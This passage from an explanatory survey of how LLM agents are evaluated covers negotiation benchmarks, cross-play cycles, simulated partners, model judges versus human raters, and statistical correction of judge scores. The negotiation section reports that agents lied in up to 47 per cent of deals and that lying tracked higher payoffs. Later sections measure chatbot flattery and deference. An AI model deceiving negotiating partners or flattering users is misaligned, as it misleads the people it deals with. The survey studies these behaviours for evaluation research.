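Game scores can also fail to distinguish between good players. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) notes that in a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives the same expected payoff. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses at random with equal probabilities wins and loses equally often against anyone. Two such players will have the same expected score, even if one of them could have spotted and exploited a predictable opponent.

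### Lies and damaged relationships

A payoff doesn't show how the agent got it. Zhu and colleagues had model judges look for lies in the transcripts and found lie rates from 11.3 per cent for Grok 4 to 39.9 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Lying was often more common when agents negotiated over price alone. The rate for o4-mini-high was 46.8 per cent in those negotiations and 6.4 per cent in negotiations over several issues. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a negotiator who can argue only about price relies more on claims the other side can't check, such as a rival quote.

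Across 3,270 multi-issue deals, agents that lied more than their opponents tended to get a larger share of the pie. An increase of one standard deviation in the difference in lying was associated with a pie share 1.9 percentage points higher, while the same increase in the difference in reputation, also scored by a model judge, was associated with a share 1.8 points lower. These associations don't prove that lying caused the better results. But a leaderboard based only on pie share gives no credit for honesty and rewards lying wherever it works. Honest agents can still do well. Grok 4.1 Fast, with a lie rate of 18.2 per cent, had the second-highest pie share in cross-play.

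Measuring honesty and reputation brings judges back into an evaluation that was meant to avoid them. Zhu and colleagues checked theirs against human annotations and a panel of other models, but acknowledge that some bias may remain. Damage to a relationship is easier to measure by results, because the evaluator can run a second episode and see whether the partner returns and on what terms. Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft did this with people in a two-round study.

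### Cross-play and cycles

In full cross-play, every strategy meets every partner, preferably in both roles, which produces a table of pairings that contains more information than a ranking. The results can also differ from those of mirror-play. Claude Opus 4.5 created significantly less value with a copy of itself than pairs of students did, yet in cross-play it ranked first in negotiations over several issues and eleventh in negotiations over price alone.

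Reducing the table to a ranking can lose something important. Suppose that three agents use different strategies. Agent A bluffs about rival offers. Agent B takes claims on trust but is honest and very patient. Agent C demands proof of everything. A beats B, because B believes the bluffs. C beats A, because the bluffs collapse when C asks for evidence. But B beats C: B can prove its claims and is happy to wait, while C uses up its turns on checking and has to concede near the deadline. Their average pie shares might be:

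| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (bluffs) | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| B (trusts and waits) | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| C (demands proof) | 60% | 40% | 50% |

No ranking fits these results, because whichever agent is placed first loses to one of the others. If A is first, for example, it ranks above C, which beats it. Each agent averages 50 per cent across the three columns, so a rating system would rate them equally and predict an even split in every pairing. That prediction is wrong by ten percentage points whenever two different agents meet.

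The averages also change with the mix of partners. If 60 per cent of partners play like B and 20 per cent like each of the others, A averages

0.6 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 + 0.2 × 50 = 54 per cent,

while B averages 50 and C 46. If 60 per cent play like A instead, C leads with 54 per cent, A has 50 and B falls to last with 46. None of the agents has changed. A developer who entered several near-copies of B in the tournament would lift A to the top.

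*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) makes the same criticism of Elo, that someone can manipulate the ratings by adding near-copies of an agent. It also gives an example in which Elo fails even though the results contain no cycle. One agent wins most of its games against each of two others, yet Elo gives it the same rating as one of the agents it beats.

Such cycles occur among trained agents. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) reports a tournament in a card game with chance and hidden information. Among the top 20 agents, 15 per cent of trios formed a cycle, compared with the 25 per cent expected if coin tosses had decided which agent was stronger in each pair. Some of the cycles may be due to chance, but in 26 of the 190 pairs the lower-rated agent clearly won the head-to-head. An agent's rank among the trained agents also did not predict its results against language models (Spearman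 correlation −0.12). *Who is a Better Player* (2025) also found cycles between language models in board games, although its best-of-three pairings leave more room for luck.

SocialGym provides contrary evidence. He and colleagues tested whether results in 18 competitive games depended on the opponents, which they divided into strong, middling and weak groups. In 21 of 25 comparisons, a model's win rate was within two percentage points of the Elo prediction. Fitting the ratings separately against each group changed them by only 8 points on average, or about one percentage point of win rate in an even contest. A single ranking therefore worked well for those models. Averaging over groups of opponents and many games could still hide a cycle between particular models in a particular game, so evaluators should publish the table of pairings along with the ranking.

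### The same agents with different partners

Partner dependence also appears in open-ended conversation. *SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several training methods on SOTOPIA-Hard, a set of 14 difficult SOTOPIA scenarios, with four partner models. All the agents in the table below started from the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The imitation agent learned to copy GPT-4o's conversations, while the Sotopia-RL and SocialRL agents learned by reinforcement learning. The scores measure goal completion from 0 to 10 and are shown with the standard deviation across five evaluation runs.

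| Agent | Partner: Qwen2.5-7B | Partner: Qwen3-8B | Partner: Qwen3.5-35B | Partner: GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5.38 ± 0.45 | 4.03 ± 0.23 | 4.58 ± 0.17 | 4.18 ± 0.37 |
| Imitation | 5.17 ± 0.32 | 3.94 ± 0.44 | 4.49 ± 0.28 | 5.11 ± 0.37 |
| Sotopia-RL | 6.92 ± 0.51 | 4.68 ± 0.32 | 4.43 ± 0.28 | 4.34 ± 0.33 |
| SocialRL | 6.34 ± 0.30 | 6.06 ± 0.23 | 6.03 ± 0.35 | 5.54 ± 0.24 |

With Qwen2.5-7B as the partner, Sotopia-RL scores highest of the four agents, 1.75 points above imitation. With GPT-5.5, it scores 0.77 points below imitation and barely above the untrained model. The average over the four partners hides this reversal, with Sotopia-RL at 5.09 and imitation at 4.68. Sotopia-RL may have learned what works on a partner much like itself, since it does best with Qwen2.5-7B, the model it started from.

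Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the reversal. If the five runs are treated as independent, the 0.77-point deficit is about three and a half times its standard error. But all five runs tested the same trained agents on the same 14 scenarios, so the result could differ with other scenarios or a newly trained agent. On the full set of 90 scenarios, imitation again scored higher than Sotopia-RL with GPT-5.5 as the partner, by 6.87 to 6.49. On the 259 test scenarios of SOTOPIA-π, Sotopia-RL stayed ahead with the same partner, achieving 60.5 per cent of its goals against 57.9 per cent for imitation.

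Wang and colleagues also built the Sotopia-RL agent themselves, so its scores may not match those of the original version. All these numbers come from a DeepSeek model acting as judge. Changing the partner changes the conversation the judge reads, which could affect the judge's errors as well as the agent's performance.

A stronger partner can lower or raise an agent's score. On SOTOPIA-Hard, GPT-5.5 as the agent scored 8.49 with Qwen2.5-7B and 6.95 with a copy of itself. On SOTOPIA-π it did better with its copy, achieving 78.9 per cent of its goals compared with 57.0 per cent with Qwen2.5-7B. A capable partner can resist better when the agents' goals conflict, but it can also help more when they don't. In the original SOTOPIA study, Zhou and colleagues described an episode in which GPT-4 and Llama 2 had to find out whether they had a friend in common. Llama 2 kept failing to answer the question,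 even after GPT-4 pointed this out, and both agents failed the task.

### People as partners

In 2023 Zhou and colleagues also tested GPT-4 with human partners. They selected the 20 SOTOPIA tasks that were hardest for GPT-4 and collected 20 episodes between two people and 40 between a person and GPT-4. Participants did not know whether their partner was a person or a model. People scored 6.15 for goal completion with each other and 5.95 with GPT-4, while GPT-4 scored 4.85 with people. GPT-4 assigned these scores, and human raters saw a similar trend.

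GPT-4 used 45.5 words per turn, compared with 16.8 for people. Before answering, it often repeated what the other person had said. It also bargained badly. With a target price of $454, it sometimes opened at that price and ended up paying more. People opened at $400 and often got a price below the target. When the two sides had to choose music, GPT-4 tended to suggest a compromise, while people tended to hold out for what they wanted.

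Choosing tasks that were hard for GPT-4 probably widened the gap, and the result is weak evidence about current models. In PieArena, GPT-5 did better than trained students when bargaining over a price. The study's lasting contribution is its design, in which people don't know who their partner is and the evaluator scores both sides.

Most evaluations use simulated partners because people are slow and expensive. An audit of simulated societies gives some reasons for caution. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The PIMMUR Principles*, examined 42 studies that used groups of language models to reproduce human collective behaviour, and were able to evaluate 34 of them. They applied six principles:

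- **Profile:** agents differ in background and personality.
- **Interaction:** agents respond to each other and not to a summary written by the researcher.
- **Memory:** agents carry information forward.
- **Minimal control:** the prompt doesn't dictate the behaviour under study.
- **Unawareness:** agents can't tell what the experiment is about.
- **Realism:** researchers compare the results with data from people, and not just with a theory.

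About nine in ten of the studies broke at least one principle, and only three satisfied all six. When five language models read the studies' prompts, they correctly inferred the experiment's purpose in 47.6 per cent of cases and flagged 65.3 per cent of the prompts as steering the agents too much. The second figure is probably too high, because the models sometimes counted an ordinary personality description as steering where human experts did not.

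Zhou, Huang and colleagues then repeated five of the experiments with the faults corrected. In a study of fake news, the original prompt had told agents to show confirmation bias. Without that instruction, the share who believed the news fell from 56.11 to 32.78 per cent. Another study had tested the theory that friendships and enmities settle into balanced patterns, such as two friends with a common enemy. In the original version, agents had often cited the theory in their reasoning. When agents had to infer relationships from conversation instead of reading them in the prompt, the share of balanced groups of three fell from 60.7 to 34.4 per cent. In a simulation of how social networks grow, however, better design brought the pattern of connections closer to data from Twitter.

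The audit covers group simulations, so its percentages don't apply directly to a partner in a two-person negotiation, but the same faults can occur there. If the prompt tells a simulated buyer to value conformity, an appeal to social norms may work because the buyer is following instructions. A partner that recognises a standard bargaining exercise may play the textbook answer. Partners that all run on one model may share weaknesses that real buyers don't have.

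Vaccaro and colleagues compared simulated and human partners more directly. After negotiating, both people and agents filled in a questionnaire about how the experience had felt. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.54, which supports using simulated partners to look for broad patterns, such as the effect of warmth. But one set accounts for only about 29 per cent of the variation in the other, too little for an agent's rating to replace a person's.

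Vaccaro and colleagues also estimated that ranking agents reliably by their negotiations with people would need at least 100 negotiations per agent, or more than 25,000 for the competition's 253 entrants. By March 2024, 259 people had completed 1,550 negotiations. A check that needs fewer negotiations is to choose a few agents from the top, middle and bottom of the simulated ranking, have people negotiate with them, and see whether they finish in the same order.

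## How closely model judges match people

Because human rating is slow, researchers usually have a language model do most of the scoring and check its scores against people's labels on a fixed set of conversations. In these comparisons, the model's agreement with people ranges from little better than guessing to about as high as people's agreement with each other.

### GPT-4 as a judge in 2023

In an early comparison, Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same instructions as SOTOPIA's human raters and had it score the same sample of about 200 episodes. The table shows the Pearson correlation between GPT-4's scores and the average human score.

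| Dimension | Models play the characters | People play the characters |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Financial and material benefits | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Relationship | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Believability | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Social rules | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Secret | 0.22 | – |

More than 74 per cent of GPT-4's scores fell within one standard deviation of the human score. When its scores differed from people's, they were more likely to be too high than too low. GPT-4 often scored above the whole range of human scores on secrets and social rules. Agents can only lose points on those two dimensions, so these high scores mean that GPT-4 did not deduct points for something that people had penalised.

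Rare leaks could explain why the correlation on secrets is only 0.22, even though human raters agreed most on that dimension, with a kappa of 0.95. Suppose that people find a leak in 4 of 100 performances and GPT-4 also finds a leak in 4, but only one performance is on both lists. GPT-4 then gets the leak rate right but misses three of the four leaks that people found. Its verdicts match people's on 94 of the 100 performances, yet the correlation is only 0.22, because it depends almost entirely on the few performances in which people or GPT-4 saw a leak.

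When people played the characters, the correlation fell on four dimensions and rose on goal completion and social rules. Zhou and colleagues report no correlation for secrets, presumably because GPT-4 gave the human players an average of 0, the maximum, which leaves no variation to correlate. They concluded that GPT-4 judges models better than it judges people, but the evidence is weak. People appeared in only 42 of the episodes, and only the fall on financial benefits is too large for sampling error to explain easily. People also played only the 20 tasks that were hardest for GPT-4, so the difference may come from the tasks rather than the players.

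### An overall verdict with four labels

Much newer judges did badly on SocialArena, a benchmark in which annotators vote on which of two replies is better. Wang and colleagues built a 152-item test set for model judges, SocialArena-RewardBench, by drawing a random sample from the benchmark and having three experts label and cross-check it. They gave each item to one randomly chosen annotator and to four language models. Each evaluator picked one of four labels (A is better, B is better, both good, both poor) and wrote a critique, which counted as correct if it was similar enough to the experts' critique.

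| Evaluator | Correct label | Correct critique |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 83.6% | 76.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.7% | 15.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 44.7% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.1% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-Max | 42.8% | 25.0% |

With 152 items, the 95 per cent margin of error for a judge is

1.96 · √(0.44 · 0.56 / 152) ≈ 0.08,

or about 8 percentage points either way. For the human annotator it is about 6 points. The best and worst judges are only three items apart, so their order means nothing, but sampling error can't account for a gap of about 39 points between the judges and the annotator.

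The judges' score of 44 per cent is higher than the 25 per cent expected from choosing among the four labels at random, but it may not show skill. Across the whole benchmark, 43.6 per cent of votes went to B and 39.2 per cent to A. If the 152 items have a similar mix, an evaluator that always answered "B" would also score about 44 per cent.

The format can also hide a judge's skill. With that mix, about 126 of the 152 items have a winner and 26 are ties. A judge that never declares a tie and picks the right winner in 67 of the 126 cases scores 44 per cent overall, and is hardly better than a coin toss at choosing between the replies. Another judge might label 60 of the 126 "both good", pick the right winner in 50 of the other 66, and label 17 of the ties correctly. It also gets 67 items right, but when it picks a winner on an item that has one, it is right about three times in four. The second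 judge could be useful to someone who only wanted to know which reply was better. A table of each judge's labels against the experts' labels would show the difference.

The judges also did poorly on critiques, where their reasons matched the experts' at most one time in four, compared with about three times in four for an annotator. Some of this difference may be stylistic, since the annotators had learned to write comments like the experts'.

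The human annotators also had better instructions than the model judges. Their guidelines included worked examples, the rule against short-sighted compromises and a penalty for inventing facts. The judges' prompt used one illustration, a quarrelling couple, to explain empathy, believable changes of emotion and moral limits. It omitted both the rule and the penalty, which may explain some of the judges' errors.

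The choice of items probably didn't put the judges at a disadvantage. Pairs of annotators agreed on only about 57 per cent of items in the full benchmark, well below the 84 per cent agreement between the annotator and the experts. This may be because a cross-checked expert label is more reliable than a single colleague's vote. The 152 items may also have been clearer than average, which should have helped the judges too.

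### Labels with a narrow definition

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found much closer agreement in *EUDAIMONIA*. Their benchmark tests whether chatbots break nine rules meant to keep users from becoming attached to or dependent on them. For example, the rules forbid chatbots from claiming to have a body or a family, or from flattering the user. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, reads a user's message, the chatbot's reply and one rule, and decides whether the reply breaks that rule.

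Six people labelled 90 of these cases, two per case. The judge agreed with them in 86.7 per cent of comparisons (a Cohen's kappa of 0.71), and the people agreed with each other in 88.9 per cent (a kappa of 0.76). In a second study, Huang and colleagues compared three judges on 180 new cases, 20 for each rule. The table shows five of the nine rules.

| The rule forbids | People with each other | Claude Opus 4.6 with people | Gemini 3.1 Pro with people | GPT-5.4 with people |
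|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented personal details | 95.0% | 97.5% | 87.5% | 92.5% |
| Expressing emotions | 85.0% | 92.5% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| Hooks that prolong the conversation | 95.0% | 82.5% | 77.5% | 57.5% |
| Deferring to a user who is wrong | 80.0% | 70.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Flattery | 90.0% | 70.0% | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| All nine rules | 86.7% | 82.2% | 79.4% | 71.7% |

With only 20 cases per rule, a difference of ten points could easily be chance, but the gap between the first and last of the five rules is larger than that. A chatbot's claim to have grown up in Ohio is explicit in the text, but to recognise flattery the judge has to decide how much praise the user's message deserved. For flattery, all three judges' agreement with people was at least 20 points below the agreement between people.

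The study's design favoured its main judge, Claude Opus 4.6. Huang and colleagues revised the wording of the rules until its verdicts matched their own reading, and the annotators were members of their research group, who may have shared that reading. Other judges applied the same wording differently. GPT-5.4 found hooks that prolong the conversation in 79.3 per cent of the replies it checked for them, compared with 49.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The three judges still ranked the chatbots in almost the same order, with Spearman correlations of at least 0.96. The choice of judge therefore has little effect on a chatbot's rank but can greatly change how often it appears to break a rule.

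Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, used a model judge to describe behaviour without grading it. In each conversation, a user asked a question, a model answered, the user objected, and the model replied. Llama 3.3 70B labelled what happened to the original claim in the final reply, whether the answering model kept its authority or deferred to someone else, how it treated the user, what support it offered and whether it apologised. One expert labelled 320 of the replies, and a second independently labelled 100 of those.

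| Label | Options | Judge and first expert | Two experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 2 | 97.2% (kappa 0.94) | 97.0% (0.91) |
| Authority | 3 | 91.2% (0.78) | 82.0% (0.56) |
| Treatment of the user | 3 | 86.9% (0.72) | 89.0% (0.69) |
| Support | 4 | 79.7% (0.67) | 70.0% (0.52) |
| Original claim | 4 | 70.9% (0.52) | 69.0% (0.54) |

The judge agreed with the first expert more closely than the second expert did, with an average kappa of 0.67 versus 0.58 across the four labels other than apology. The judge compares well partly because the experts themselves found some of the labels hard to apply.

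The judge usually agreed with the experts on whether a model had kept or dropped its original claim, but often disagreed on the finer distinctions. The label for the claim had four options: maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced. Where both experts had chosen the same option, the judge matched them only 44.9 per cent of the time. When Alnasser and colleagues merged "maintained" with "modified" and "abandoned" with "replaced", the match rose to 85.2 per cent.

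Some of the rise from 44.9 to 85.2 per cent is mechanical, because a question with two answers offers fewer ways to be wrong. The judge put about 83 per cent of all 32,340 replies in the "kept" group, so an evaluator that always answered "kept" might come close to 85 per cent. The two figures also cover different sets of replies, since merging the options turns some disagreements between the experts into agreements. But kappa also rose, from 0.52 to 0.67 over the 320 replies that the first expert labelled. The judge was therefore better at the simpler question, though by less than the rise in percentages suggests.

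The 44.9 per cent is strange because a judge should do better on cases that two experts find clear. It corresponds to 31 of the 69 replies on which the experts agreed, while the judge matched the first expert on about 78 per cent of the other 251. The replies that the second expert labelled may have included an unusual number of partial revisions.

### Where people disagree

Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, found the more usual pattern, in which model judges do worse on items people disagree on. For their dataset, UPHELD, professional writers composed everyday dialogues, such as an adviser helping a student choose a major, and language models wrote alternatives to the next turn. Five annotators compared each alternative with the writer's version for content and style, and judged whether it was reasonable at that point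 in the dialogue. Agreement among the annotators was low, with an average kappa of 0.33.

Subasic and colleagues sorted the items by how many annotators agreed, and measured how often a model judge gave the most common human answer. They tried yes-or-no and five-point scoring.

| Annotators who agreed | Judge, yes or no | Judge, five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Two of five | 75.5% | 34% |
| Three or four of five | 80% | 38% |
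| All five | 93% | 63% |

Disagreement among people accounts for some of a judge's apparent errors, but not all of them. When only two of five people give the winning answer, a judge that misses it may still agree with one of the other three. But all five people agreed on about a quarter of the items, and on those the judge with a five-point scale still gave a different answer 37 per cent of the time.

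These results also show how much measured agreement depends on which items the evaluator keeps. The yes-or-no judge would agree with people 93 per cent of the time in a test that included only unanimous items, but less often on ordinary conversations, because people would disagree to some extent about most of them.

### Consistency and accuracy

Developers can check a judge without human labels by running it several times on the same item. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, tested whether judges that pass this check also agree with people. Two small judges that run on a local computer, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each scored 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3 per cent of the answers, and Qwen for 92.3 per cent, but their correlations with the average score from nine people were only 0.275 and 0.340.

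The nine annotators' scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with each other, so disagreement among people can't explain the judges' low correlations with human scores. Both judges also scored too high, LLaMA by 23 points on average and Qwen by about 10. Correcting that bias would not raise the correlations, because the judges were wrong about which answers were better.

The correlations are little guide to how well current models judge social behaviour, because both judges are small and old and were scoring a very weak model, GPT-2, on questions about facts, mathematics, reasoning, instructions and writing. The difference between consistency and accuracy applies to other judges too. Running a judge again can expose random variation in its scores, but not a mistake that it makes every time. If a judge gives a fawning reply 8 out of 10 on three runs, the developer will probably get another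 8 on a fourth but still won't know whether the reply deserves it.

### Does the kind of question explain the results?

Model judges may be good at applying a narrow, defined label and poor at deciding who handled a situation better overall. This would explain why they nearly matched people in *EUDAIMONIA* and fell far short in SocialArena.

Differences between the judges are a weak alternative explanation, because GPT-5.4 was a judge in both SocialArena and *EUDAIMONIA*. It chose the right label for 44 per cent of the SocialArena items and agreed with people in 81 and 72 per cent of comparisons in the two *EUDAIMONIA* studies. All the judges in this section are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, both released in September 2026, and newer models may do better on both kinds of question.

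Chance explains part of the gap, because random guesses match people's answers more often with the two options in *EUDAIMONIA* than with the four in SocialArena. After correcting for chance with free-marginal kappa, GPT-5.4 scores 0.25 in SocialArena and 0.62 and 0.43 in *EUDAIMONIA*. The correction favours the SocialArena result because it assumes that all four labels are equally likely, when two of them received 83 per cent of the votes. A model can still score well with four options. Llama 3.3 70B, an older model, reached 80 per cent on the four-way label for support in the study by Alnasser and colleagues.

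Overall verdicts should be harder to agree on because a person and a judge can agree on every detail and still weigh money and friendship differently, as with the two car sellers. SocialArena's annotators had guidelines that settled some of these trade-offs, but the judges had a shorter prompt and had to decide more of them themselves.

A narrow question is not enough to make model judges match people, though. *EUDAIMONIA* defines flattery, but the judges still fell well short of people. UPHELD's questions are also narrow, but the judges' scores correlated with human scores at no more than 0.40 for content and 0.35 for style. A simple measure of how similar two texts are in meaning reached 0.58 for content. By contrast, goal completion in SOTOPIA sounds like a broad judgement, yet GPT-4 did best on it.

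A better dividing line may be whether the evaluator can find the answer in the text. An apology or a claim to have a family appears there directly. SOTOPIA's judge is given the agent's goal, so it can often compare a target price with the price in the final agreement. Deciding whether praise is excessive requires a sense of proportion, and deciding whether a compromise will cause trouble next month requires a prediction. This distinction would also fit the judge's high agreement with game results in SocialGym.

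Differences in prompts are a more serious rival explanation. In UPHELD, asking the yes-or-no judge to explain its answer lowered its correlation with people from 0.40 to 0.23 on content and from 0.35 to 0.15 on style. Judges also did less well with the human raters' instructions than with prompts written for judges. Effects of this size could account for a good part of the gap between *EUDAIMONIA*, which adjusted its rules to suit its judge, and SocialArena, where the judges' prompt omitted some of the annotators' rules.

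The studies also selected their material differently. Huang and colleagues chose messages that had already led at least one chatbot to break a rule, according to Claude Opus 4.6, the same model that later served as the judge. This favours violations that the model can recognise. SocialArena pairs replies from 15 models, some of them close in ability, so many of its comparisons may depend on small differences. The annotator's 84 per cent shows that people could usually see those differences, but a judge may find them harder to detect than an open rule violation.

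The type of question therefore remains a plausible explanation, and a better one than the choice of model or the number of options, but these studies can't separate its effect from those of prompts and item selection. None of them has the same judges and people answer both kinds of question about the same conversations. SocialArena's 152 items would suit such a test. Judges and people would all get the full guidelines and answer a few yes-or-no questions about each reply, such as whether it invents a fact or excuses someone who cheated, before choosing the better one. If the judges matched people on the details but still failed on the verdict, their difficulty would be in weighing the details. If the full guidelines closed most of the gap between judges and people, the original prompt would have been the main cause.

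## Checking a judge when reasonable raters disagree

An agreement test treats the human label as the correct answer. When several people rate an item, that label usually comes from a majority vote, which can produce a clear winner even when most of the raters would have accepted either answer.

Suppose ten people compare two replies to an upset friend. Six would accept either reply, three would accept only A, and one would accept only B. The form allows one choice, so the result depends on how the six resolve their indifference:

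| How the six vote | Votes for A | Votes for B | People who accept A | People who accept B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All for A | 9 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| Evenly split | 6 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| All for B | 3 | 7 | 9 | 7 |

If all six raters who accept both replies slightly prefer B, it wins by 7 votes to 3 and is recorded as the correct answer, although more people find A acceptable. Something as minor as the order of the replies on the screen could cause that preference. A model judge that also accepts both replies but slightly prefers A is then marked wrong on the item.

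The lean could also be a real preference. If the six like B a little more, 7 to 3 is an accurate count of what people prefer, and a developer who wants the more popular reply should choose B. One who mainly wants to avoid replies that people reject should choose A, which only one person in ten rejects. The vote alone doesn't show how many people reject each reply.

### What a single choice leaves out

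*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Wallach and colleagues, 2024) traces disagreement between reasonable raters to two faults in rating instructions. Ambiguous instructions leave out information that raters need. An American asked whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory may think of a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team and answer no, while a Dutch rater may think of a wartime slur and answer yes. Vague instructions leave a boundary undefined, such as how much praise counts as flattery.

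Either fault can make several answers seem reasonable to the same person. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. It differs from ordinary disagreement. The three people who accept only A disagree with the one who accepts only B, but the other six each find more than one answer reasonable.

The framework starts from each rater's response set, which contains every rating that the rater finds reasonable. In the example the possible sets are {A}, {B} and {A, B}, with shares of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. A forced choice turns each set into one answer. If *f* is the probability that someone who accepts both replies votes for A, then

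share of votes for A = 0.3 + 0.6*f*.

With *f* = 0, A gets 30 per cent of the votes, and with *f* = 1 it gets 90 per cent. The evaluator then has to combine the ten answers, and can do so in four ways:

| What raters mark | How the evaluator combines the answers | Result if the six lean to B |
|---|---|---|
| One choice | Most common choice | B |
| One choice | Share of votes | A 0.3, B 0.7 |
| Every reasonable option | Options that at least half the raters accept | A and B |
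| Every reasonable option | Share of raters who accept each option | A 0.9, B 0.7 |

The last step is to score the judge with a measure that suits how the raters' answers were combined. If they were reduced to the most common choice, the measure is usually percent agreement. If they were combined into the share of raters who accept each option, it can be the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the judge's shares and the raters' shares.

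The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two judges. Suppose that over repeated runs the first judge accepts A 90 per cent of the time and B 70 per cent, exactly as people do, but leans to A when it has to choose between them. The second accepts only B in 70 per cent of runs and only A in the other 30 per cent. If we compare their votes with people's, the second judge is perfect and the first is wrong. If we compare acceptance rates instead, the first has a mean squared error of zero and the second has one of ((0.9 − 0.3)² + (0.7 − 0.7)²) / 2 = 0.18.

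Collecting more votes doesn't solve this. A 7–3 result would also occur if seven people accepted only B and three accepted only A, and then A would be acceptable to three people instead of nine. Guerdan and colleagues prove that an evaluator can recover the response sets from forced choices only when the task is fully specified, meaning that the form has an option for every possible response set. A yes-or-no question becomes fully specified if the evaluator adds a "maybe" option and tells raters to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable. SocialArena's "both good" label partly meets this requirement, but someone who finds both replies good may still vote for the better one.

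### How much the choice of measure matters

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, factuality and relevance. Judges selected by the usual forced-choice comparison performed as much as 31 per cent worse than those selected using response sets. An earlier version of the paper reported a loss of about 34 per cent on toxicity.

Guerdan and colleagues tested judges on Civil Comments, a collection of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. They imagined a filter that removes a comment if enough raters consider "toxic" a reasonable label, and measured how often a judge's ratings led to the same decision as people's. The usual method, which picks the judge that agrees most with the majority label, selected Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its decisions matched people's for 55 per cent of comments, compared with 84 per cent for Mistral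 Small.

But Civil Comments contains only forced choices, so the researchers had to assume what share of raters who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". When they assumed 20 per cent or less, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best judge by both methods. The order reversed at 30 per cent. They consider 30 per cent plausible because the two judges closest to human ratings had values of 32 and 44 per cent. However, the other three had values between 4 and 11 per cent, and all five values describe models rather than people. The test therefore shows that the usual method can choose a much worse judge, but it is weaker evidence of how often this happens.

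Simulations in the same version suggest how to spend a labelling budget. Collecting three ratings per item instead of one improved the choice of judge more than any other change. One rating per item on a fully specified form worked as well as three on a form that left raters to guess. Raters' random mistakes mattered less than their biases, because random mistakes make the labels noisier for every judge alike, whereas each judge has its own bias.

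Guerdan and colleagues recommend specifying the task fully where possible. Otherwise, they recommend asking raters to mark every reasonable option and comparing the results using a measure such as mean squared error. In the earlier version, they suggested comparing the full distributions of votes when only forced choices exist, but in the later one they found this unreliable too. The framework covers fixed lists of options, including ordered scales, but not continuous ones. On SOTOPIA's relationship scale, for example, a rater could mark 0, 1 and 2 as equally defensible.

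An evaluator who can't collect new ratings can at least estimate how much the labels might misstate a judge's accuracy. The 2024 framework counts a response as correct if it matches any reasonable answer. If a judge matches the majority label on 70 per cent of items, and a random sample suggests that 20 per cent of items have more than one reasonable answer, the judge's accuracy by this standard lies between 70 and 90 per cent. The standard is lenient, because a judge that always picks the least popular reasonable answer gets full credit.

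Using response sets also requires choosing what share of raters must accept a reply for it to pass. In the ten-rater example, both replies pass if the threshold is 50 per cent, but only A passes if it is 80 per cent. Guerdan and colleagues argue that whoever will use the judge should set this threshold, because the reasons for caution differ between a content filter and a leaderboard.

### Correcting many scores with a few labels

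A developer may have model scores for a thousand episodes and human scores for only a hundred. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two. The developer takes the judge's mean over all episodes and adds the mean human-minus-judge difference on the labelled ones:

estimate = (1/N) Σ Jᵢ + (1/m) Σ (Hⱼ − Jⱼ).

J is the judge's score and H the human score. The first sum runs over all N episodes and the second over the m labelled ones. If the labelled episodes are a random sample of the N, the judge's average error on them is an unbiased estimate of its average error on all of them, so the formula removes the bias. The variance of the estimate is

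Var = σ_H² / N + (1/m − 1/N) · σ_D²,

where σ_H² is the variance of the human scores and σ_D² is the variance of the human-minus-judge differences. A judge that scores every episode exactly two points too high has a σ_D² of zero, so the correction handles it perfectly. Only errors that vary from one episode to another add uncertainty.

Suppose the judge's mean over 1,000 episodes is 7.4. On 100 randomly chosen episodes its mean is 7.5, while people's is 6.6. The difference is −0.9, so the corrected estimate is 6.5. If both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 2 and the differences have one of 1.5, the variance is

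4/1,000 + (1/100 − 1/1,000) · 2.25 ≈ 0.0243,

which gives a standard error of about 0.16.

| Method | Estimate | 95 per cent margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 1,000 episodes | 7.4 | ±0.12 |
| People alone, 100 episodes | 6.6 | ±0.39 |
| Judge with correction | 6.5 | ±0.31 |

The uncorrected judge's estimate has the narrowest margin of error, but it is centred on the wrong value. The corrected estimate is as precise as one based on about 165 human labels alone.

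With a poor judge, the correction can do more harm than good. If the differences vary more than the human scores themselves, the developer would get a more precise answer by ignoring the judge. A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by giving the judge a weight λ:

estimate = mean human score + λ · (judge's mean on all episodes − judge's mean on labelled episodes).

Setting λ to 1 gives the original formula, and setting it to 0 leaves only the human scores. The best weight in the example is 0.72, which makes the 100 labels worth about 187. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for this effective number of labels:

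N_eff = m / (1 − ρ²(1 − m/N)),

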